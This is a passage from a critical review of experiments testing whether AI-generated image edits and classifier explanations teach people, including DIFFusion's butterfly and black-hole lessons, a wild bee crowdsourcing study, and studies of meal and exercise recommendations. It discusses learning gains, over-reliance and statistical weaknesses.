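For the teaching experiment, Chiquier and colleagues recruited students who knew nothing about either subject and divided them into three groups of ten. One group spent three minutes looking through a folder of real images, each labelled with its category. The other two groups spent one minute on the folder and two minutes on videos that turned images of one category into the other, with one minute for each direction. One of these groups watched DIFFusion's edits, and the other watched edits by the best rival method.

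Everyone then labelled 50 images, 25 from each category, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the average percentage correct, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired real images | 78.6 (13.7) | 61.6 (22.8) |
| Real images and the rival's edits | 77.2 (11.5) | 62.8 (16.8) |
| Real images and DIFFusion's edits | 90.8 (4.8) | 87.8 (10.4) |

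DIFFusion's group outscored the group that saw only real images by 12 points on black holes (p = 0.016) and 26 points on butterflies (p = 0.004). Nobody saw a classifier's prediction, so copying can't explain these gains. The appeal of watching a video can't explain them either, because the rival method's group also watched videos, and DIFFusion's group outscored it by 14 points on black holes and 25 on butterflies, with standard errors of about 4 and 6.

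Ten people per group are therefore enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, provided the groups were alike at the start. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers assigned people to groups, and it reports no pre-test. Ten per group are also too few to show precisely how large the benefit is. Calculated from the standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the gain over real images is about 3 to 22 points for black holes and 10 to 43 for butterflies. A gain of only 3 points would hardly justify the work of making the black hole videos.

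Scores in the group that saw only real butterflies varied so widely that at least one person must have scored below 50%. Perhaps some people had settled on a wrong rule or mixed up the two names. Nine out of ten people who saw DIFFusion's edits scored above 80%. Much of the average gain may have come from people who would otherwise have found nothing useful in three minutes.

No group in the experiment studied well-matched pairs of real photographs, which worked fairly well on their own in Wang and Vasconcelos' lessons on warblers. Such pairs are easy to find for butterflies and would avoid the risk of generated details that no real butterfly has. The researchers also report no later test of what people remembered.

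### Why the rival's edits did not help

The rival method also recovers a photograph's noise, but it learns a made-up word for each category, adjusting the numbers that represent the word until a diffusion model can use it to produce pictures like the examples. It then regenerates a Monarch's photograph with the word for Viceroy in place of the word for Monarch. DIFFusion instead starts from a description of the individual photograph and shifts it.

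On butterflies, the rival's edits changed the classifiers' answer every time, as DIFFusion's did. But Chiquier and colleagues observed that the rival methods missed the line on the hindwing. The rival's edits also altered the photographs more overall, scoring 0.289 on a standard measure of visible difference, compared with 0.218 for DIFFusion. A learner comparing the before and after images would therefore have seen many changes, but not the most useful one. The classifiers must have responded to something else in the picture, so an edit that changes a classifier's answer may still teach a learner nothing useful.

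The black-hole edits may have failed for the opposite reason, because the changes were too slight to notice. They were the faintest of any method, at 0.045 against DIFFusion's 0.076. They changed the classifiers' output only half the time, though learners saw only the successful ones. Chiquier and colleagues chose the best rival method by how little it altered the images. Another method, which used the plain names of the categories as descriptions, succeeded on 73% of the black holes and might have been a stronger comparison.

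The rival's edits may have taught people something. People who watched them had only one minute with the real images but did about as well as people who had three. Either the edits helped about as much as two more minutes with the real images, or people had little left to learn from those images after the first minute.

### Two grasses and their backgrounds

Squirreltail grows in dry climates and Canada wild rye in more humid ones, so their surroundings differed in the photographs, which came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures. When DIFFusion turned photographs of squirreltail into wild rye, it changed the background more than the plant. In terms of the two-number example, the average vectors differed in a number for greenery, so adding Δc made the scene greener.

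Nobody used these edits to teach people, but a learner who watched dry ground turn lush might conclude that lush surroundings mean wild rye. An ordinary unaided test could miss her reliance on this spurious cue. If the test photographs came from the same collection, the background would usually match the species, and she would score well without looking at the grass. But she would mistake a squirreltail in a watered garden for wild rye. A test can expose this mistake only if it includes plants in untypical surroundings.

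The butterfly photographs also came from iNaturalist. DIFFusion's edits added the hindwing line, so learners had a good cue, but the experiment did not establish which cue they used. Testing learners on butterflies cut out from their backgrounds would have helped settle this.

In another collection, the dachshunds appeared in jungles and the corgis in deserts, but DIFFusion mostly changed the dog's shape and size rather than the background. Chiquier and colleagues suggest this is because the two dogs differ more from each other than the grasses do and stand out more clearly from their surroundings. They see the method's sensitivity to such biases as partly an advantage, since an edit that changes the background reveals a problem with the photographs.

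A teacher could therefore check the edits before showing them to anyone. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a way to do this, although its purpose is to correct classifiers. A person sees each original next to its edited version and keeps or discards the edit. An automatic version uses a map of where the genuine features are, and discards an edit if more of the change falls outside those areas than inside them. For the grasses, an outline of the plant could probably serve as this map. Neither check would work well for the black holes, because nobody had a list of genuine features to check the edits against.

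### Exaggerated moths and altered X-rays

A generated image can also teach by exaggerating the features of the category the original already belongs to, much like inking in the line on a drawing of a Viceroy. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2025) does this by adjusting the pixels to raise a neural network's score for the correct category. For one species of moth, this enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. The network was specially trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input. With ordinary networks, such adjustments have little effect on what people see.

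Learners sorted the images and saw the correct answer each time. As the lesson went on, the exaggeration faded and the images became harder. A control group did the same number of practice trials on randomly chosen, unaltered images. Everyone then took a test on new, unaltered images without feedback. Talbot and colleagues ran the experiment with moths, skin lesions and samples of colon tissue, and the learners beat chance by 33% to 72% more than the control group did. If the control group had scored 20 points above chance, for example, the other learners would have scored about 27 to 34 points above it. They also finished training in 20% to 23% less time. These results are for exaggeration and the easy-to-hard order together, so the gains can't be attributed to the altered images alone.

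Evidence from medical counterfactuals is much weaker so far. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 medical students and doctors for *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*. During the main learning task, each person saw a real X-ray of a patient who was healthy or had pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Next to it were two generated versions of the same X-ray, one for each of the other two conditions, and the person had to pick the one that showed a named condition.

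Accuracy rose by 6.8% from the first half of the 18 trials to the second (p = 0.04). Participants received no feedback, and there was no control group, so familiarity with the task could account for the rise. The scoring makes this more likely, because people answered by moving a slider between the two images, and accuracy measured how close they came to the correct end. Someone who moved the slider further towards the same choices could score higher without learning anything about X-rays.

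The participants' next tasks were to tell real X-rays from generated ones and to choose treatments, so the study did not measure whether they had become better at diagnosing real patients. In an earlier task, they had diagnosed real X-rays more accurately than generated ones. Mohr and colleagues suggest that the generated images may contain subtle flaws, which would be a particular problem in a lesson about subtle differences.

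## Wild bees: a large study that found no lasting learning

For their wild bee experiment, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited about 1,200 crowd workers, far more than took part in the chest X-ray study. Two of the six groups saw a classifier's answers without explanations. The researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier study on whether explanations teach, although the heatmap lessons with EXPLAIN had appeared six years before.

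### Three bees and six kinds of help

The workers had to tell apart three species of *Andrena* that people often confuse.

| Species | Thorax | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|
| *A. bicolor* | Fuzzy orange | Shiny brown |
| *A. flavipes* | Fuzzy brown | Shiny brown |
| *A. fulva* | Fuzzy orange | Fuzzy orange |

The three species form rule-based categories, as did the striped discs that people learned to sort much better after reading a sentence of instruction. A fuzzy orange abdomen means *A. fulva*, and the colour of the thorax separates the other two. The paper doesn't say whether the instructions stated this rule, but they included a typical photograph of each species, which workers could look at again at any time.

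Each worker sorted 30 photographs in three blocks of ten, first alone, then with the classifier's help, then alone again. Workers were not told whether their answers were right. The photographs came from a pool of 45 that the classifier had not been trained on. Each block had five easy photographs, for which the classifier gave the true species a probability of at least 80%, and five hard ones, some of which the classifier got wrong.

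In the second block, every group saw the species that the classifier predicted. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its prediction. The other four groups saw the prediction, the confidence and an explanation:

- Two groups saw concept-based explanations, the image patches marked green (relevant) or red (not relevant). The marks came from a method called CoProNN in one group and from one called TCAV in the other.
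- Two groups saw example-based explanations, each with three similar training photographs. The groups differed in the method that measured similarity, Gradient Similarity or Representer Point Selection.

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) describe in *CoProNN* how they produce the concept-based explanations. An entomologist names the features that separate the species, and an image generator draws pictures of each feature from a short description, such as "smooth shiny dark brown bee". The classifier's network turns these pictures, some random pictures and the photograph being explained into lists of numbers. The program finds the pictures closest to the photograph and marks a feature as relevant if enough of them show it. TCAV instead finds the direction in the network's numbers that separates pictures of a feature from random pictures, then checks whether shifting the photograph's numbers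 in that direction would raise the score for the predicted species.

CoProNN's explanations could leave out a feature that learners need to tell species apart. In tests with five species, a full explanation for *A. bicolor* had to mark both "fuzzy orange" and "shiny brown" as relevant, but CoProNN marked only one with confidence. An explanation that marks only "shiny brown" is the same as the one for *A. flavipes*, and one that marks only "fuzzy orange" is the same as the one for *A. fulva*. The explanations for *A. bicolor* averaged 0.78 on a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and marking just one of the two features scores 0.71.

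### No better at the end than at the start

Accuracy rose in all six groups in the second block, then fell in the third to about where it had been in the first. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanations considerably improved people's performance while the help was on the screen, but the groups that saw only predictions improved by about the same amount.

Workers' answers matched the classifier's 57% of the time in the unaided blocks and 72% of the time in the assisted one. The researchers also report that help from the classifier cut workers' uncertainty by more than half. However, they measured uncertainty by how much workers' answers to the same photograph differed, not by asking workers how sure they felt. People who copy the same prediction will give the same answer.

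The paper shows the accuracy scores only in a chart, without significance tests or confidence intervals. But the experiment had about 200 people per group before exclusions, enough to detect fairly small effects. If scores varied as much as in Wang's butterfly lessons, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 2 points. A gain of 11 or 12 points, like those from heatmaps on retinal scans and Chinese characters, would have been obvious, but readers could easily miss a gain of 2 or 3 points in a chart.

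### What could have hidden some learning

Chiaburu and colleagues take the similar scores in the first and last blocks as a sign that the explanations did not teach. They mention that tiredness may have affected scores in the last block. If tiredness lowered scores by five points and learning from the explanations raised them by five, the two scores would be equal. The study had no group that practised without AI, which would have shown how much scores rise or fall over 30 photographs without its help.

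For the same reason, the study can't show whether the predictions alone taught people anything, though they may have. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, novices trained with an AI's predictions but without the diagnostic features behind them. They later did better on unaided cases than novices who had trained without AI.

The comparison between groups in the last block is stronger evidence. People who had seen explanations did no better than people who had seen only predictions. Everyone had sorted the same number of photographs, so tiredness can't explain this result unless explanations are more tiring to use than predictions alone. Adding a group that worked without AI would not have changed this comparison.

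Low effort could have hidden a real difference even in this study. The researchers paid $0.06 per "task suite", Toloka's term for a page of tasks. If each block counted as one suite, a worker earned $0.18 for the whole session. The researchers excluded anyone with fewer than three correct answers in any block, but guessing gets 3.3 out of ten right on average. Someone who guessed every time would have about a 70% chance of passing one block and about a one in three chance of passing all three. If half of the remaining workers had been inattentive, a true gain of ten points would have looked like five. The rise in the second block shows that many workers at least read the predictions, but copying a species name takes less effort than studying four photographs of bees.

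The classifier's mistakes may also have undone some of the learning. A worker who sees a wrong species name with a matching explanation has evidence for the wrong rule, and nothing on the screen corrects the mistake. The hard photographs, which made up half of each unaided block, could also have reduced the measured gain. If some of them did not show the thorax or abdomen clearly, even a worker who had learned the rule would have had to guess.

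Ten assisted photographs, though few, should be enough to learn a two-part rule. Learners in the warbler experiment studied ten pairs of birds, and those who watched DIFFusion's edits had three minutes. The lesson is more likely to have been too short to show the slower kind of learning, in which people develop a feel for a category through long practice.

The reference photographs probably concealed little learning. They may have left workers less to learn, but accuracy rose when the predictions appeared, so the unaided scores had room to improve. Workers also had the reference photographs in the last block, when anyone who had learned to compare the thorax could have made better use of them. Differences in difficulty between the blocks probably don't explain the lack of improvement either, since each block had the same mix of easy and hard photographs.

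#### The missing answers

The most important limitation is probably that workers got no feedback on whether their answers were correct. This may have prevented learning, though it can't have hidden any learning that took place. When a worker and the classifier disagreed about a bee, the worker could not find out which was right. In the heatmap experiments with butterflies and scans, learners saw the true category after every answer.

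Learners may need more than the correct answers. In *The role of automated feedback in training and retaining biological recorders*, Van der Wal, Sharma and colleagues (2016) asked 48 biology students to identify 20 photographs of bumblebees in one sitting, with an identification guide at hand. All of them saw the correct species after each answer. One group also read a short computer-generated text comparing the correct species with the one the student had chosen. This group's accuracy was almost 20% higher by the end, while the group that saw only the answers did not improve overall. In a second experiment, with 50 photographs over five weeks, the lead was 12% and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

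These texts drew on an expert's identification rather than a classifier's, and the students were probably more interested in bees than crowd workers are. All the scores come from the training itself, but each was for a photograph that the students had not yet received feedback on, so copying can't explain the gain. The experiment suggests that people can learn from explanations of bees in a single session if they are also told the right answer.

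A wider comparison gives similar results, though it covers only assisted performance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies in which people worked with AI. They compared the joint result with the better of the two results achieved by the person or the AI alone. When people saw explanations but no true answers, the joint result was worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they saw both, it was better by 0.30, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain these results.

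### Agreement with wrong predictions

The bee study also recorded how often workers gave the classifier's answer when the classifier was wrong. In those cases, workers in the explanation groups also saw an explanation that supported the wrong species.

| Shown with the photograph | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3% |
| Same, with concepts from CoProNN | 47.7% |
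| Same, with concepts from TCAV | 45.3% |
| Same, with examples from Gradient Similarity | 63.0% |
| Same, with examples from Representer Point Selection | 69.1% |

Chiaburu and colleagues write in their abstract that people copy the classifier more often when they see explanations. In the table, this is true only for examples. All four explanation groups also saw the classifier's confidence, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. Compared with that row, agreement with the classifier was 11 to 17 points higher with examples and 5 to 7 points lower with concepts.

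The paper doesn't give the number of answers behind these rates. If there were about 200 per group, the standard error of a difference would be about 5 points. The increase with examples would then probably be real, while the decrease with concepts could easily be due to chance.

Some of this agreement would have occurred without copying. A random guess matches a wrong prediction a third of the time, and a photograph that misleads the classifier may mislead people in the same way. The paper does not report how often workers made the same mistakes unaided, so the 47.3% in the first row does not measure over-reliance, and the differences between groups are more informative.

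The examples may have been so persuasive because of how the program chose them. If the classifier mistakes an *A. bicolor* for an *A. flavipes*, the program picks the most similar photographs from those the classifier also calls *A. flavipes*. The worker sees three bees that look a lot like the one in question, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. A concept patch is easier to check, because a worker can see whether the bee has a fuzzy orange abdomen.

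Chiaburu and colleagues took an earlier pilot study with 80 people and five species as showing that explaining predictions with concepts helps people spot the classifier's errors. After exclusions, workers agreed with the wrong prediction in 24 of 82 answers (29%) when they saw only the prediction, and in 16 of 68 (24%) when they also saw concepts. But this difference is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points.

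### Judging digits in an unfamiliar script

A person can reject a misleading example only if they notice how it differs from the item in question and know that the difference matters. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested how people judge such examples when they lack this knowledge. The 96 participants, all native English speakers from the US, the UK or Ireland, judged a classifier's readings of handwritten digits. One set of digits was familiar, and the other came from Kannada, an Indian script.

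Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its label. They then saw handwritten digits one at a time, each with the classifier's answer and three similar images from the training data. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the answer and how helpful the examples were. In each set, 12 of the classifier's answers were right and 9 were wrong.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
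|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for right answers | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong answers | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time spent on a right answer | 11.5 s | 13.3 s |
| Time spent on a wrong answer | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |

The percentages appear to leave out ratings of 3, the middle of the scale. If so, people who gave any other rating to a wrong reading of a Kannada digit accepted it more often than they rejected it. They spent as long on these items as on the wrong readings of familiar digits, so haste doesn't explain the difference. They also rated the examples as fairly helpful and trusted the classifier about equally with both scripts.

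Ford and Keane suggest that people who know a script have learned how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. A 2 with a loop is still a 2, but someone new to Kannada can't tell from one typical image of each digit whether an extra curve is just a matter of handwriting. Workers in the bee study had a similar problem, since they had one reference photograph per species.

Everyone in this experiment saw examples, so it can't show whether people would have caught more of the errors without them. An earlier study by Kenny and colleagues, which Ford and Keane summarise, included people who saw no examples. Even with familiar digits, people who saw examples rated the classifier's errors as less wrong than those who didn't. Neither study measured learning, because people judged the classifier's answers rather than reading new digits by themselves.

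Better examples may help people who lack background knowledge. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used the features that most influence the classifier to select examples that represent their category well. They report that in a study of 98 people, again with Kannada digits, these examples significantly improved non-experts' evaluation of the classifier's answers.

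## Learning while deciding: meals and exercise plans

People have to see a difference to tell bees or handwritten digits apart, but in two linked studies from Harvard University they judged described cases, such as which of two meals contained more fat, or which exercise suited a retired woman who wanted to become more flexible. The meals also came with pictures, but the hard part was knowing that avocados are fatty, rather than spotting the avocado in a salad.

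Another difference is that people here read a program's explanations for help with a decision, whereas in the butterfly and bird experiments they read them as part of a lesson. Anything they learned was incidental learning, a by-product of doing something else. This is common at work, where someone who asks a colleague about one problem may handle the next one better.

### Three kinds of help with meals

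In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. There were three questions on each of eight facts, with the facts mixed together. People answered the first question about a fact without help, the second under one of three conditions, and the third without help again, to test whether they had learned the fact. Paid participants typically finished all 24 questions in about six minutes.

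Two of the conditions used no AI. In one, people saw only "Correct" or "Not quite" after answering. In the other, they also saw a one-sentence explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". Earlier research with this quiz had found that people learned from such explanations, but learned no more from correctness feedback alone than from no feedback.

In the remaining condition, people got help from a program called the "Meal Assistant". The researchers wrote its answers themselves instead of using a classifier. The answers were always right, although people read in the instructions that the program sometimes made mistakes. Its explanations were the same as those in the condition without AI. After answering a question with its help, people did not find out whether they were right.

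The form of help changed from one experiment to the next:

- In the first experiment, people saw a recommended meal and the explanation before choosing.
- In the second, they chose a meal, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer.
- In the third, they saw the explanation before choosing, but no recommendation.

Gajos and Mamykina scored each person's improvement since the first question about each fact as a share of the improvement still possible:

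```
c = (later − first) / (1 − first)     if the score rose
c = (later − first) / first           if the score fell
c = 0                                 if it stayed the same
```

With two questions, someone who goes from one right answer to two scores 1, while someone who goes from two to one scores −0.5. If people usually get more than half of the questions right, the average will therefore be slightly above zero even if nobody learns anything. This makes the score more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring how much people learned. The score is also coarse, because eight facts spread over three conditions leave only two or three questions per person in each.

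The table shows the average scores.

| Help from the Meal Assistant | People | With the help on screen | Later, without help | Later, after correctness feedback only | Later, after feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after the person's own choice | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation alone | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

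All three kinds of help significantly improved people's choices while it was on the screen. Only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than correctness feedback did (p = 0.0007). People learned about as much from it as from the explanations they read after answering. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new volunteers (the paper gives their number as both 270 and 300), and every significant difference appeared again.

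### Does a ready answer stop people from thinking?

Gajos and Mamykina argue that a recommendation removes the reason to think about the explanation. Someone who reads that the Meal Assistant recommends the salad can just choose it, whereas someone who reads only that avocados are fatty has to look for the avocado and work out which meal to choose. Using the fact in this way makes her more likely to remember it.

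The idea came partly from research on navigation. Dey and colleagues compared two map displays. Both showed people where they were, and one also had arrows showing when and where to turn. People found their way equally well with either display, but those without the arrows learned more about the area.

No single experiment with the meals compared an explanation alone with an explanation and a recommendation, so the argument depends on comparing different groups of people. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, and most in the third were paid crowd workers. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because everyone in the repeat of the third experiment was a volunteer, and scores after correctness feedback were similar in all three experiments.

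The researchers inferred how hard people thought from how much they learned, rather than measuring it directly, so the results can't confirm that thinking caused the learning. The display also differed slightly between conditions, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. Gajos and Mamykina doubt that this mattered much, because people in the feedback condition learned from the explanations even though nothing drew attention to them.

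That feedback condition is a problem for the simplest version of the argument. With only two meals to choose from, "Not quite" reveals the right answer as clearly as a recommendation does, yet people still learned from the explanation next to it. In the second experiment, people using the Meal Assistant went through almost the same sequence. They chose a meal, then saw the right answer and the same explanation, but they learned no more than from correctness feedback.

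Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to information from human experts than from an AI, or to feedback on their answer than to optional advice. People may also have accepted or rejected the recommended meal without reading further. Perhaps people want to find out why when they know they were wrong, but not when they merely disagree with a program. If any of these explanations is right, learning depends on how people regard the answer they are shown, as well as on whether they see one.

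*Tool and Trainer?* is also evidence against the idea that a ready answer prevents learning. Novices in that study learned from an AI's predictions alone, though less than novices in a companion study who also saw diagnostic features. The meal quiz gave people little chance to learn this way, because each fact came up only once with help.

Explanations without a recommendation helped some people more than others. Gajos and Mamykina divided people by need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. High scorers improved by 0.388 and low scorers by 0.255 (p = 0.02). This would make sense if learning depended on a willingness to work out the answer.

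### Explanations from a program that makes mistakes

The Meal Assistant was always right, so anyone who followed its explanations got the right answer and a useful fact. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations from a simulated AI that was wrong on 4 of 15 questions. The 964 participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, and answered questions without the AI's help before and after.

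The explanations were true even when the AI was wrong, but in those cases they didn't support its choice. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, the AI might favour running over pilates because running demands as much effort as the person can manage. This is true of running, but it doesn't make running better for flexibility.

Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations (p = 0.04), but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often (p = 0.04). People with a high need for cognition showed no such difference in learning, although they had gained more in the meal quiz. Learning did not differ significantly among the experiment's six kinds of help in either half of the participants, so the results only weakly support leaving out the recommendation.

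Learning and over-reliance can increase together. A person may think carefully about a true but irrelevant fact, choose the wrong exercises because of it, and remember the fact later. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people who follow a wrong answer have not necessarily failed to think.

The study mainly tested programs that chose the kind of help separately for each question. The researchers trained these programs on the answers of 142 earlier participants. A program trained to improve people's assisted answers succeeded, but one trained to improve their later unaided answers did no better on those than any fixed kind of help. The researchers suspect that the explanations were partly responsible, because choosing an exercise means weighing one advantage against another, and the explanations only gave facts about single exercises.

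### Predicting the learner's mistake

In their next study, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) changed the content of the explanations. They argue that most explanations are one-sided because they list the reasons for the AI's choice and ignore what the user was thinking. A doctor who had a different drug in mind learns why the AI's drug is good, but not why hers is worse. A contrastive explanation would include that comparison, but the program would need to know which drug she had in mind.

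The alternative is obvious when there are only two meals, but in the new task people chose from seven exercises, so the program had to predict which wrong one a person was likely to consider. One of the fictional people was Natalie, who is 62, retired, not very active and not overweight. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. Four modules produced the explanation for her case.

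**The AI's answer.** The first module gives each exercise a score for how well it suits Natalie:

```
score = w₁·g₁ + w₂·g₂ + … + w₇·g₇
```

Each *g* measures how well an exercise fits the character in one respect, and each *w* is the importance of that respect. Two of the measures cover intensity (too hard or too easy), three cover goals (heart and lungs, muscle, flexibility), and two cover preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). The researchers derived 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises from a kinesiology expert's choices, then fitted the weights so that the exercise the expert preferred tended to score higher. For new characters, the model's predictions matched the expert's choices on 86% of pairs. The model selected pilates for Natalie.

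The second module predicts the mistake a person is likely to make. It uses the same formula with different weights, fitted to 100 choices by 20 crowd workers, who picked the best exercise only 30% of the time on their own. The highest-scoring exercise other than the AI's answer is taken as the likely mistake. For Natalie, this was resistance training.

**The difference.** The third module compares the two exercises in each respect, using the expert's weights:

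```
difference = w·g(pilates) − w·g(resistance training)
```

The paper doesn't give Natalie's scores, so the numbers in this table are made up.

| Respect | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Building muscle | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Flexibility | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Preferences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

A positive difference favours pilates and a negative one favours resistance training. The module leaves out anything that is equal for the two exercises, much as Chang and colleagues left out the parts of a bird that novices already notice.

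The last module is a language model, GPT-4, which receives Natalie's description, the two exercises and the list of differences. It writes the explanation from a template, adding everyday knowledge to connect the differences to Natalie. The screen first shows that many people would choose resistance training for her. According to the explanation that follows, resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility because it lengthens the muscles. The other modules had already fixed the answer and the reasons, so GPT-4 had little room to invent things. One of the researchers checked all the explanations and found only occasional confusion between indoor and outdoor preferences.

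The one-sided explanation for Natalie gave reasons for choosing pilates based on intensity, goals and preferences. Someone considering resistance training would have to work out for themselves that flexibility was the only real difference between the two.

Many programs compare their answer with their own second choice, without any model of people. In a check on fictional characters, the predicted mistake matched the AI model's second choice about 63% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the second choice as the contrast, so it can't show how much the model of laypeople adds to that simpler method.

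### What 628 people learned

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 crowd workers and analysed the results of 628. Each answered five questions alone, 14 under one of five conditions, and five more alone. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14 questions. The paper doesn't mention telling participants whether their answers were correct.

One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's suggestion with a one-sided explanation. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion contrasted with another exercise before choosing, either the predicted mistake or a random one. In both groups, the screen presented this other exercise as many people's choice. The last group chose first and then saw why the AI's suggestion was better than their own choice.

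The table shows the share of correct answers on the last five questions, adjusted for each person's score on the first five. The p-values are corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Help on the 14 middle questions | Unaided score afterwards | Compared with no AI | Compared with one-sided explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – | – |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | not significant | – |
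| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 | p = 0.02 | not reported |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 0.43 | p = 0.006 | not significant |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 0.47 | p = 0.00004 | p = 0.02 |

People who saw the predicted mistake learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations. The gain was modest. They averaged about 2.35 correct answers out of five, compared with 1.95. Guessing among seven exercises would give 0.7.

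The evidence that anticipating people's misconceptions helped is less firm than the paper's title implies. The fairest test is the comparison with explanations that used a random exercise as the contrast, which had the same layout and the same kind of text. Scores were 0.47 with the anticipated misconception and 0.41 with the random exercise, a difference that was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.09). Contrasts with a random exercise led to scores only two points higher than one-sided explanations did, so having a contrast doesn't seem to have helped much either. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs and was worth considering. They expect a bigger difference in medicine, where a random treatment would often be absurd.

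Contrasting the AI's choice with the learner's own scored 0.43, which was not significantly different from 0.47. This contrast ought to work best, because it doesn't require predicting what the learner would choose. However, people in this group who chose the same exercise as the AI saw a one-sided explanation instead, because there was no mistake to discuss.

Members of this group answered every question before seeing the AI's suggestion, so their first answers also show whether they were learning as they went. Over the 14 questions, these answers moved slightly closer to the expert's choice (a correlation of 0.15 with the number of questions done). The group without AI showed no overall improvement, so practice alone probably taught people very little.

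#### Weaknesses in the comparison with no AI

The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable than those among the other four groups. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but as the paper describes it, this rule applied only to the groups with AI. Removing low scorers and careless participants from only those groups would make the AI look more helpful. The reported statistics also imply that the group without AI was much smaller, with about 87 people compared with 125 to 146 in each of the others. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

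No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations. People could have learned something from the suggestions alone, for instance that boxing and aerobics are the right choice more often than most laypeople think. The higher score after one-sided explanations was not significant, and it may not have been due to the explanations at all. The comparison between one-sided and contrastive explanations avoids this problem because both groups saw suggestions from the same AI.

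In the bee experiment, which also gave no correctness feedback, people learned no more with explanations than without them. The results may differ because the exercise explanations contained facts that were true even when the suggestion was wrong. Someone who saw pilates wrongly recommended could still learn that pilates improves flexibility, whereas the explanation for a wrongly named bee supported a false rule.

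### Over-reliance, confidence and open-mindedness

The contrastive explanations did not make people better at noticing the AI's mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people gave the same wrong answer 58% of the time with one-sided explanations, 58% when the contrast was the predicted mistake, 54% when the contrast was random, and 59% when people had chosen first. None of these differences was significant. People with AI got 14% of these questions right, compared with 29% for people without it.

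The design probably raised these rates. For the wrong suggestions, the researchers used the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake, so some people would have picked it anyway. The predicted mistake shown next to it was the second most likely error, so neither exercise was right. People who rejected the suggestion were more likely to pick this alternative than people who had not seen it, so a contrast that included the right answer might have reduced over-reliance.

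In earlier studies, people who made their own choice before seeing an AI's advice followed its mistakes less often. That did not happen here. Buçinca and colleagues think an explanation of why the person's own choice was worse may have been persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of choosing first.

Across the groups with AI, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. People who saw one-sided explanations felt more competent than those without AI, although they had not learned significantly more. People whose choices the AI criticised felt less competent than the other groups with AI, although their later score was the second highest. They also felt less free in their decisions than people who saw a contrast before choosing, and less connected to the AI than everyone else who used it. A developer who relied on users' opinions would probably drop this design, even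 though it taught people at least as much as one-sided explanations did.

The researchers also measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence and opinions that conflict with one's own. Among people who saw the predicted mistake, those high in open-minded thinking scored 0.52 on the final questions and those low in it scored 0.42 (p = 0.01). Among people who saw one-sided explanations, the scores were 0.40 and 0.38. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that contrasts help open-minded people more.

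That would fit an explanation that gives people two options to consider, but the evidence is thin. Showing that open-minded people gain more from a contrast requires the gap of 0.10 to be reliably larger than the gap of 0.02. Each of the four scores has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 0.08 difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 0.06. Less open-minded people also scored slightly higher with the predicted mistake than with one-sided explanations. Need for cognition, which had mattered in the meal quiz, made no significant difference here.

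All the learning in both studies is short-term, because people answered the final questions in the same session.

### Related experiments

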